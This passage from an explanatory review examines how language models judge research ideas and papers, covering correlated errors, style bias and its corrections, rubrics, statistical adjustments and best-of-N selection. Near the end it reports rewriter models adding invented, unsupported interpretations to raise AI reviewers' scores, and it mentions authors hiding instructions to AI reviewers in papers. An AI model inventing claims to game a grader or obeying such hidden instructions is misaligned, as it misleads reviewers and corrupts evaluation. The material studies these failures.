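Pooling still helped, since 2.4 reviewers judge better than one. As in *SoundnessBench*, if the models remembered the papers' public reviews, this more likely improved their results than worsened them.

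The panel's written comments also overlapped. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. If each model had independently found half of them, the eight would have missed only 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The share missed measures overlap with human reviewers more than thoroughness. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out, it gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed, and some of the human complaints may have been wrong.

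### Rebuttal, discussion and decision

After a conference's reviewers give their first scores, authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers read one another's comments and may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher, then weighs everything and recommends a decision, rather than simply averaging the first scores. Wei and colleagues took the models through these stages and compared their output with the human record at each one.

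After the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Suppose human reviewers give a paper a 4 and four models give it 5, 6, 7 and 8. If discussion changes the models' scores to 6, 6, 7 and 7, the result looks more certain, but the average is still 6.5, which is 2.5 points above the human score. Discussion can correct a mistake only if at least one model hasn't made it or can be persuaded by the evidence that it is a mistake.

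In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from the models' reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. If each model had independently contradicted the conference on 30% of papers, all nine would have done so on about two papers in 100,000.

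The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% is weaker evidence. The real area chairs had read those same human reviews, so reading them makes the chairs' decisions easier to predict. The conference may also have been wrong about some of the papers.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. These goals can easily conflict, because a model told not to conform can give a different score without a better reason, which lowers the correlation between models' scores but adds noise.

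### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so we should expect them to share some errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or an architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so building a panel from the best model of each company does not ensure that the models' errors are independent.

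Some questions are also hard for every model. The self-published study *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found that most of the agreement between models disappeared after adjusting for the difficulty of each item. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them. Switching providers therefore won't make a hard paper easier to judge, and if all eight judges overrate a paper because its flaw is difficult to see, their average will overrate it too.

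AI reviews of conference papers show the same lack of variety. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and described a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much both about a single paper and across different papers.

### How many repeats to run

A pilot can settle this. Score about ten items ten times each, and calculate the standard deviation σ of the scores for the same item. The average of *k* runs then has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*, so getting it down to a target *t* takes (σ/*t*)² runs. With the standard deviations that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured on a 10-point scale, the numbers are:

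| Judge | Standard deviation of one score | Runs to reach 0.5 | Runs to reach 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the six judges | about 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 7 | 25 |

Twenty-five runs are rarely worth paying for, because after the first few, most of the remaining error is error that the judge repeats every time. Suppose these repeated errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 with one run, 1.03 with four and 1.00 with infinitely many. Three to five runs will usually be enough for a fairly steady judge. An odd number avoids ties if the verdict is a majority vote.

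To compare two groups, such as the ideas from two automated systems, scoring more ideas once each is generally better than scoring the same ideas repeatedly, because new ideas average out differences between ideas as well as noise in the scores. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeats, since it mostly makes the judge repeat one of its possible scores without making that score more accurate.

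### When another model family helps

A second model family is worth adding if it is about as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes. To check this, researchers can have both judges score a sample with a reference standard, subtract the reference from each score, and correlate the two sets of errors. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two judges' scores reduces the typical error by 19%. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%.

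Averaging in a much weaker judge gives worse results than using the better judge alone. When the correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.3, an equal-weight average beats the better judge only if the other judge's errors are less than about 1.5 times as large. When the correlation is 0.8, the limit is about 1.1 times. These figures assume that the user has already corrected for differences in the strictness and spread of the judges' scores, for example by converting each judge's scores to ranks. Otherwise the judge with the more widely spread scores will have more influence on the average.

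To find flaws, it makes more sense to combine the judges' lists of objections than to average their scores. A flaw that only one of four models detects barely changes the average, but it stays on the combined list, where a person can check it against the paper. The combined list will also contain more false alarms, so a person needs to check every objection.

### What disagreement between judges reveals

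Much of the disagreement between judges comes from differences in strictness. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, some models rated nearly every paper a weak accept or better, and others rated fewer than a fifth that highly. Two judges that differ this much in strictness can disagree on most verdicts and still rank the papers identically.

Disagreement about the ranking is more informative than a difference in strictness, because at least one of the judges must be wrong about some papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so the models differed in more than strictness.

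Judges can disagree about individual items and still share a bias. The two judges in RQ-Bench agreed barely more often than chance, yet both tended to prefer the model's questions, while the experts tended to prefer the authors'. It makes sense for a human reviewer to check the papers on which judges disagree, but a reviewer who checks only those will miss every error that all the judges share. A human also needs to read a random sample of the papers on which the judges agree.

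## Correcting a judge's bias

Repeating judgments and pooling them does not remove the biases they share. Reducing those biases requires changing the judge's instructions, the text it reads, the judge itself, or the scores it has given.

### Telling the judge to ignore style

The easiest correction is to add a line to the prompt. Ji and colleagues tested this on SciStyleBench by asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring. In their most detailed comparison, with Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, the added instruction made all three measures worse. The style bias index rose from 0.639 to 0.746, the substance recognition rate fell from 0.800 to 0.750, and the adversarial win rate fell from 0.900 to 0.773.

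Qwen3.5-4B was already the best of the judges at recognising substance, so its recognition rate had the furthest to fall. The same prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's recognition rate from 0.46 to 0.73, though its style bias index also rose, from 0.28 to 0.46. DeepSeek-V3.2 became slightly less sensitive to style and slightly worse at recognising substance. The prompt made little difference on average across the four general-purpose judges, so it's only worth using after testing it on the particular judge.

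Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that judges follow instructions to reward style. Instructions to discount style are probably harder to follow, because the judge has to work out how much of its favorable assessment came from the wording, and the instruction doesn't help with that.

### Labelling the style before the judge scores

SciStyleExtractor, which Ji and colleagues built, tries to supply the missing information. It works in three steps:

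1. A small model reads the idea, along with any background papers the judge will see.
2. It writes a label with the type of style, the text's distance from plain presentation, and an instruction for the judge. For the oyster-shell idea, the label might be "grand narrative, far from neutral, give no credit for the claim about food security".
3. The judge reads the original idea together with the label and scores it. The judge is "frozen", which means that the training changes only the small model.

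Ji and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-4B and trained a small set of added weights on 2,000 examples, with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher. The extractor first learned to write labels from examples. A second stage then compared the judge's scores under two conditions, once with an ideal label and once with the extractor's own label. If *P* is the judge's probability of giving each score *y* with the ideal label and *Q* is its probability with the extractor's, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

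KL = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)).

Suppose that with the ideal label, the judge would give the grand oyster-shell idea a 6 with probability 0.8 and a 7 with probability 0.2, while with the extractor's label it would give each score with probability 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, and it would be 0 if the probabilities matched. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, this second stage lowered the style bias index only from 0.406 to 0.380 and slightly lowered the other two measures.

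Across the four general-purpose judges, SciStyleExtractor raised average substance recognition from 0.504 to 0.759 and the adversarial win rate from 0.554 to 0.899. The style bias index only fell from 0.566 to 0.501, and that average hides a split between the judges:

| Judge | Style bias index, without → with labels | Substance recognition rate | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
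| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The two larger models became more sensitive to style, possibly because they had given many tied scores before. A judge that starts to use more of its scale will show larger shifts of every kind. Either way, the labels mainly improved these judges' ability to recognise substance. The labels barely helped OpenReviewer, whose scores had collapsed. Its recognition rate on the fixed set of papers rose only from 0 to 0.02.

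### Why labels from a general model overcorrected

Ji and colleagues also tried labels from a strong general-purpose model that they hadn't trained for the task. With these labels, Qwen3.5-4B won every adversarial comparison, but its style bias index doubled to 1.279 and its substance recognition rate fell to 0.497. They attribute this to noisy or overly strong labels.

The invented scores given earlier for the oyster-shell idea show how that could happen. Suppose the judge takes two points off any version labelled as stylised. The hollow version with grand framing drops from 7 to 5 and correctly loses to the plain version, which scores 6. But the sound idea with a grand narrative also drops from 7 to 5, and the sound but overconfident version drops from 5 to 3. These two are now one and three points below the paraphrase, so the style bias index rises from 1 to 2. If the enriched version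 is also labelled as wordy, it falls from 7 to 5 and loses to a plain version with less content.

The trained extractor may have some of the same fault. In every adversarial pair, the strong idea is written plainly and the weak one is packaged persuasively, so a judge can win just by penalizing the packaging. Llama-3.1-8B's adversarial win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.94, but its substance recognition rate reached only 0.57, as one would expect if most of the gain came from the label. A fairer test would include the reverse case, a strong idea in grand language against a weak one in plain language.

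The training and test examples are also too alike. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the benchmark's rewrites from a fixed list of styles, and the extractor was trained on rewrites of the same kind, so it may have learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's version of a grand narrative. Ji and colleagues report no results for unfamiliar styles, other rewriting models or researchers' own exaggerations. Anyone training such an extractor should keep at least one style and one rewriting model out of the training data and test on those.

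### Rubrics and checklists

Evidence is mixed on whether describing the criteria in more detail leaves a judge less room to be swayed by style. Sternlicht and colleagues removed the definition of novelty from their prompt and had six judges assess ideas from human-written papers one at a time. Without the definition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 10.3 points of F₁ and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.0, while GPT-5.2 got worse by 5.9 and GPT-5.4 by 5.2. The other two hardly changed.

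Their rubric's warning against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods was more clearly useful. When judges compared human ideas with model-written ones in pairs, every judge did worse without the warning, perhaps because language models often propose such combinations. But when scoring ideas one at a time, GPT-5.4 did better without it, by 10.0 points on human ideas and 6.9 on the set that included model-written ones.

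Clearer rubric wording doesn't necessarily help either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most. The judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). The texts were summaries, health answers and conversations, but the same could easily happen with research proposals, because two judges can agree on what "rigorous" means and both be wrong about a particular plan.

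Checklists work better when each item has a definite answer. "Is there a group of plants without shell?" leaves less room for framing to affect the answer than "How rigorous is the trial?" In *Idea2Plan* (2025), people and models answered yes-or-no questions about 30 research plans. Two annotators gave the same answer 88.4% of the time, and GPT-5 reached an F₁ of 0.937 against the final human answers. Every judge was still lenient, giving more wrong yeses than wrong noes.

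Allowing partial credit seems to lower a judge's agreement with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades reports from AI research agents, found that removing partial credit, which reduced the scale from three levels to two, raised agreement by about 20 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76. Much of that rise is due to chance, because guessing scores roughly 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Agreement still rose as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, from about a third to a half.

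Average scores can also hide a judge's leniency. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts and GPT-4.1-mini rated, from 0 to 4, how fully answers to scholarly questions covered each checklist item. Their averages differed by only 0.11, but the model rated 26.0% of the items as completely covered, while the experts rated 12.3% that way.

Checklist items that require judgment still leave room for the judge's bias. When Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded research plans using the checklists of Goel and colleagues, including their condition about overlooked flaws, agreement between the judges was only 0.37 to 0.42 (kappa). A checklist also gives no credit for strengths it doesn't list.

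### Putting every item into one plain format

Another approach is to remove the packaging before the judge sees it. A language model rewrites each item into the same fields, and the judge scores only those. For a grand version and a hollow version of the oyster-shell idea, the result might be:

| Field | Grand version | Hollow version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does crushed shell reduce blossom-end rot? | Does crushed shell reduce blossom-end rot? |
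| Comparison | 200 plants with shell, 200 without | Not provided |
| Measurement | Plants with rot after one season | Not provided |

Rewriting removes "new chapter in food security" from the grand version and turns the hollow version's "rigorous trials" into two empty fields. This only works if the rewriter leaves those fields empty. A helpful language model might fill in a sensible comparison, and the judge would then credit the author for it. *SGHA* (2026), a system for finding research problems, therefore marks missing fields as "not provided" and forbids filling them in later. It also hides which system wrote each candidate.

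*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) takes the opposite approach to missing detail, requiring every idea to have a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words, including equations with explanations. These limits remove the advantage of length, but the minimum lengths and compulsory equations could push the rewriter to invent detail for an idea that has none. The system also removes notes about design choices that an idea's author had left open. Ideas from other sources have no such notes, so keeping them would penalize ideas for their authors' honesty (an "honesty tax"). Removing the notes makes the comparison fairer, but the judge loses information that a funder would want.

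Sternlicht and colleagues tested how a plain format affects accuracy. They had Claude Opus 4.6 convert every abstract into two fields, purpose and mechanism, and told it to leave a field empty if the abstract didn't cover it. In standalone scoring, no judge improved significantly. GPT-5.2 lost 6.3 points on both test sets, and GPT-5.4 lost 8.2 on the set with model-written ideas. The judges also became more sensitive to changes in the prompt, some of which now flipped more than two thirds of the verdicts.

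This test measured accuracy in judging novelty, not the effect of grand language, so plain formatting may still have reduced that effect. But the format has to suit the criterion. Sternlicht and colleagues told the rewriter to leave out specific numbers. That makes sense for novelty, but a judge of soundness would need to know that the trial has 200 plants per group.

### Giving the judge related papers

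Giving a judge related papers should make it rely less on the author's claims of novelty. In SciStyleBench, related papers reduced the effect of style, but they also made the judges worse at recognizing substance.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which five retrieved abstracts had turned the judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a loose collection of known parts. It then called the idea novel because none of the five papers contained all of them, apparently treating those papers as the entire literature.

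More searching didn't solve this. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited searches for earlier papers, reached an F₁ of 78 on the set with model-written ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, given five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. The two judges used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that searching did harm.

Purpose-built novelty checkers did even worse. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collects papers by keyword and text snippet, filters them by similarity, and ranks the rest by how closely they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. It then shows the judge examples that experts had labelled novel or not novel. Sternlicht and colleagues, four of whom had worked on this checker, compared it and the AI Scientist's novelty checker with ordinary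 prompts on the same models. The cheapest ordinary prompt beat both checkers by 8 to 29 points and cost up to 32 times less.

Giving a judge literature helps most when the question is about the supplied papers. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three PhD students and a judge rated 20 ideas after reading the same papers. The judge's rank correlation with the students was 0.680 for novelty relative to the papers that had inspired the idea, 0.504 for novelty relative to a wider search, and 0.307 for quality. With 20 ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, so the correlation for quality could be due to chance.

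A program can also limit the judge's influence by calculating part of the score. *LigBench* (2026) computes a novelty score from an idea's similarity to retrieved papers and combines it with the judge's own estimate:

final novelty = 0.7 × similarity-based score + 0.3 × judge's score.

If a sentence about global food security raises the judge's score by one point, it raises the final score by only 0.3. But a vague idea can still score high on the calculated part, because it resembles no particular paper.

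### Scientific Judge and the citation record

All these methods start with an existing judge. The alternative is to train new ones, as Tong and colleagues did with Scientific Judge, a family of models that predict citations.

They began with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same time. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs are from physics. The judge sees only titles, abstracts and publication dates.

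For each pair, the model writes eight answers with its reasons. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. Training then strengthens each answer according to its advantage,

*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the model learns a lot from its rare mistakes. If all eight are right, every answer equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

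The test required a judge to pick the right paper from each pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7% and the smallest model from 5.3% to 61.9%. The smallest model's initial score was so far below 25% that it must have been picking mostly by position, and much of its gain came from learning not to. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, which is too close to 82.7% to separate on 1,000 pairs, but its score may reflect memorization of which papers became famous. Memorization can't explain Scientific Judge's improvement, because its accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that came out after the underlying model's release.

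### Does it learn quality or popularity?

The best evidence that the judge tracks quality comes from peer review. On pairs of ICLR submissions, the 30-billion-parameter judge chose the one with the higher review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. It had trained only on citations, so it must have learned something that reviewers also value. But this was an easy test, because each pair matched a paper from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth.

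Other results are closer to measures of popularity. The judge predicted Altmetric scores, which count attention in news, social media and similar places, almost as well, at 86.3%. It was also explicitly prompted to pick the paper with more citations.

Tong and colleagues found that training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and when their topics were closely matched. So the judge hasn't only learned to recognise famous groups or fashionable subjects. On 160 pairs of biology papers, training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more pairs judged correctly.

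Scientific Judge can fairly be described as predicting how other researchers will receive a paper. Reception depends partly on quality, but the judge reads only the abstract, so it can't check whether the results support the claims. Tong and colleagues also didn't test whether grander wording changes its choices. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested other trained judges by having a model reword the better idea in each pair, and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that ordinary paraphrasing has little effect on those judges, but it doesn't show how they respond to exaggeration. Most of them also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

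### Adjusting scores for length and outcomes

Statistical corrections adjust a judge's scores afterwards, without changing the judge itself. Length is the simplest bias to correct this way, because a program can count words. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite Kousha and Thelwall's finding that, in many fields, text length is more strongly associated with ChatGPT's evaluations than with experts' evaluations.

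A correction for length should remove only the judge's excess over experts, since a longer proposal may deserve a higher score. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.4 points for every extra 100 words, and experts' scores for the same proposals rise by 0.1. The excess is 0.3, so a proposal 300 words longer than average should lose 0.9 points rather than the full 1.2. Grandness is harder to correct this way because someone first has to measure it.

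A second correction turns scores into probabilities of some outcome, such as acceptance. In Platt scaling, an analyst uses past cases to fit *a* and *b* in

P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × score)).

With *a* = −4 and *b* = 0.9, a score of 4 means a 40% chance of acceptance and a score of 5 means 62%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to probabilities this way and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 or 0). It was 0.215, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.243, so that model's scores contained little usable information about acceptance.

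The probabilities also depend on how common acceptance is. Half the papers in that sample were accepted. For a conference that accepts 30%, the odds must be multiplied by 0.3/0.7, which lowers the 62% to 41%.

Platt scaling makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove a framing bias, because a higher score always becomes a higher probability. With the invented *a* and *b* above, Sonnet 4.6's average scores of 4.58 for the confident versions and 4.17 for the cautious ones become probabilities of 53% and 44%.

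Adjusting a judge's scores to match how people would have judged each item requires human ratings, but perhaps not many. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), which covers general tasks rather than science, statistical models fitted to between 20 and 320 human-rated examples consistently outperformed the raw machine judgments. Putting rated examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

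### Correcting an average with a small expert sample

Often the aim is to learn the average quality of a large set, such as all the proposals from one automated system. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many machine scores with a few expert ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation for yes-or-no verdicts, and it works the same way for scores:

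corrected average = judge's average on the unrated items − average of (judge's score − expert score) on the rated items.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 proposals and gives them an average of 7.4. Experts rate another 50, chosen at random from the same system's output, and give them an average of 5.6. The judge gives those 50 an average of 7.5, so it overrates them by 1.9 points. Subtracting 1.9 from 7.4 gives a corrected average of 5.5 for the 1,000 proposals.

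The 1,000 machine scores add less than one might hope. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average rating of two experts on 50 proposals. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.56. Take 0.55, and suppose that the judge's scores and the expert ratings both have a standard deviation of 1.5. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of

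√(1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.55 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 1.42.

The standard error of the corrected average is √(1.5²/1000 + 1.42²/50) = 0.21. With the 50 expert ratings alone, it would be 1.5/√50, also 0.21. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the machine scores hardly make the estimate more precise.

A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives the machine scores a weight according to how useful they are. With the best weight here, about 0.52, the standard error falls to 0.18. The 50 expert ratings are then worth as much as 70 would be without the judge. The gain depends heavily on the correlation:

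| Correlation between judge and experts | What 50 expert ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.55 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 219 |

A realistic judge of proposals can therefore save some expert time, but not much. Even a correlation of 0.55 may be optimistic, because the proposals in *IdeaScientist* came from nine systems, and some of the correlation may come from telling good systems from bad ones.

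The correction is more useful when a bias affects two groups differently. Suppose one system writes grandly and another plainly, and the judge gives them average scores of 7.8 and 7.0. Experts rate 50 proposals from each and find that the judge overrates the grand system by 2.4 points and the plain one by 1.1. The corrected averages are 5.4 and 5.9, so the order reverses. The standard error of the difference is about 0.29, so the plain system's lead of 0.5 could be due to chance, but the grand system's original lead of 0.8 is almost certainly wrong. If the analyst had pooled the samples and subtracted the average bias of 1.75 points from both scores, the grand system would have kept its lead.

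This corrects only averages, so it can't show that a particular proposal with an 8 deserves a 6. The experts also have to rate a random sample. If they rated the judge's 50 highest-scored proposals, many of those would be there because the judge had overrated them by chance, and the correction would be too large for everything else. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which pairs people compare next, which the ordinary version can't handle.

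## Choosing and improving research by a judge's score

Correcting a judge's average score does little to help someone pick the five best ideas out of several hundred. An idea can score high because of luck or wording as well as quality, so the ideas a judge ranks highest are also the ones it is most likely to have overrated. The problem gets worse when authors or automated systems write with the judge in mind.

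### What the best of 100 is worth

Suppose a judge scores 100 ideas and a lab carries out only the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The quality of the winning idea is usually much less exceptional. If expected quality rises in a straight line with the score, the average gain over a random pick is

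gain = *r* × *m*,

where *r* is the correlation between score and quality, and *m* is the expected height of the top score above the mean. Both the gain and *m* are in standard deviations.

| Ideas to choose from | Top score (*m*) | Gain in quality if *r* = 0.15 | Gain in quality if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.49 | 1.62 |

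If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.15 with quality, picking its top-scoring idea out of 100 gains about 0.4 standard deviations of quality on average, which puts that idea ahead of roughly 65% of the pool. With a correlation of 0.5, the idea is ahead of about 89%. The lower correlation is realistic for some judges. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores for ICLR 2026 papers, although human scores are noisy too, so the correlation with quality may be higher. With such a judge, writing ten times as many ideas adds only about 0.1 standard deviations of quality, far less than raising the judge's correlation to 0.5 would add.

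The correlation also has to be measured on the kind of pool the lab will choose from. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to have good answers. Picking the top-scored answer to each prompt captured 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. The formula predicts 47% from the overall correlation and 27% from the same-prompt correlation. Ties probably explain some of the remaining shortfall, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the pairs. The correlations in *IdeaScientist*, which mixed proposals from nine systems, may have the same problem.

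*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a related drop in accuracy among judges of AI research agents. The judges picked the verified run less often from a group with four to seven faulty runs than from a pair with one faulty run. Some of that drop is inevitable, because guessing is right half the time with two runs and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

### When style supplies part of the score

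The formula treats everything in the score except quality as noise. To add style, suppose that

score = quality + style + noise,

where quality and style each have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3. The table shows the gain from choosing the best of 100.

| Effect of style | Correlation of score with quality | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Style adds to the score and is unrelated to quality | 0.45 | 1.12 |
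| Style adds to the score, and weaker ideas tend to have a grander style (correlation −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.63 |

In the second row, style lowers the quality of the winning idea by only 0.13 standard deviations, but that idea is also 1.12 standard deviations grander than average. The third row is closer to the case where authors use grand language to make up for a thin method, and there style halves the gain.

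A judge's bias can barely change the average score and still determine which ideas are chosen. Suppose that 10% of the ideas in a large pool are written in a grand style, that this style adds half a standard deviation to their scores, and that they are no better or worse than the rest. The bias then raises the pool's average score by only 0.05 standard deviations.

| Ideas that the lab keeps | Share of them in the grand style |
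|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Top half | 13% |
| Top tenth | 20% |
| Top hundredth | 28% |

In SciStyleBench, Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in the plain style, ranked them again in each of the other styles, and counted how many ideas entered or left the top of the list. Switching styles changed 4.6% of the top five, or about one place in every four rankings, and 15.9% of the top 30, or nearly five places in each ranking.

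Ji and colleagues changed the style of every idea at once, so any bonus that all the ideas shared cancelled out. The rankings changed only because of noise and differences in how much each idea's score rose or fell. This is why their figures seem to contradict the invented example, where the bias mattered most at the very top. In a real pool, where some authors write grandly and others plainly, style would probably change more rankings.

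The lower rate for the top five is still surprising, because random shifts in bell-shaped scores should change at least as large a share of a top five as of a top 30. Perhaps a few ideas scored far above the rest, or many tied for first and the tie-breaking rule picked the same ones each time. Some of the 15.9% may also be ordinary variation between runs.

### Papers rewritten to please the judge

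Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when authors react to the judge by having a language model rewrite their papers, which they call "paper laundering". They chose 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite each one, with no new experiments and no human check. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the papers. The two rewriters, four rewriting prompts and three reviewers made 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

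All three judges raised more scores than they lowered. The two GPT judges tended to raise them more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues connect with self-preference. But because both rewriters were GPT models, the difference could also mean that Claude is harder to sway in general. Testing the judges on papers rewritten by Claude would have helped separate the two explanations.

Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mostly stylistic, but the rewriter had the judge's review of the original paper, including its list of weaknesses and questions. A clearer answer to a reviewer's question can be a real improvement, so the 0.45-point gain doesn't measure the effect of style alone. It is similar to the 0.38-point gain from Opus 4.8's combined rewrites in Li and colleagues' study, where the rewriter hadn't seen a review.

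Some changes made the papers worse. Baumann and colleagues found that the more substantial edits were mostly invented material, such as interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The rewriters also added emphatic words, such as "robust", and hedges, such as "may". Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that cautious wording lowers scores, but the rewritten papers' scores rose anyway, possibly because the reviews had asked for more careful claims.

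The rewritten papers were also more alike. Baumann and colleagues compared abstracts and introductions using cosine similarity, and the average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, a small but consistent change. They overstate its statistical significance because their test treats 6,903 pairs of texts as independent, although 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs and each paper appears in many of them.

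The reviews became slightly more alike too:

| Average similarity between | Human reviews | AI reviews of original papers | AI reviews of rewritten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Claude's reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 | 0.564 |

Nearly all of the extra similarity comes from replacing human reviewers with AI ones, and rewriting the papers adds only about 0.01. The AI reviewers reused stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of the papers. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may come from giving every AI reviewer the same prompt.

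If every author rewrote their paper this way, a conference could raise its acceptance threshold by about half a point and accept much the same papers as before, but those papers would be more uniform and contain more unsupported interpretations. If only some authors did, they would take places from the others. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Automatic rewriting is harder to police because conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing.

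### Training a model on a judge's score

Selecting ideas by a judge's score can only pick out grand wording that is already in the pool, but reinforcement learning on those scores can produce more of it. The judge's correlation with quality on ideas written before the training is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on ideas written afterwards.

Jiang warned in HindSight against optimising ideas for a judge, but there is little evidence about how training models this way affects the research ideas they produce. In the few studies with expert ratings, the experts mostly preferred the trained models' output. None of these studies measured whether the output became grander.

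The best evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose judge was a frozen copy of the model in training, equipped with a checklist for each research goal. Afterwards, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, but the plans didn't improve in every respect:

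| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

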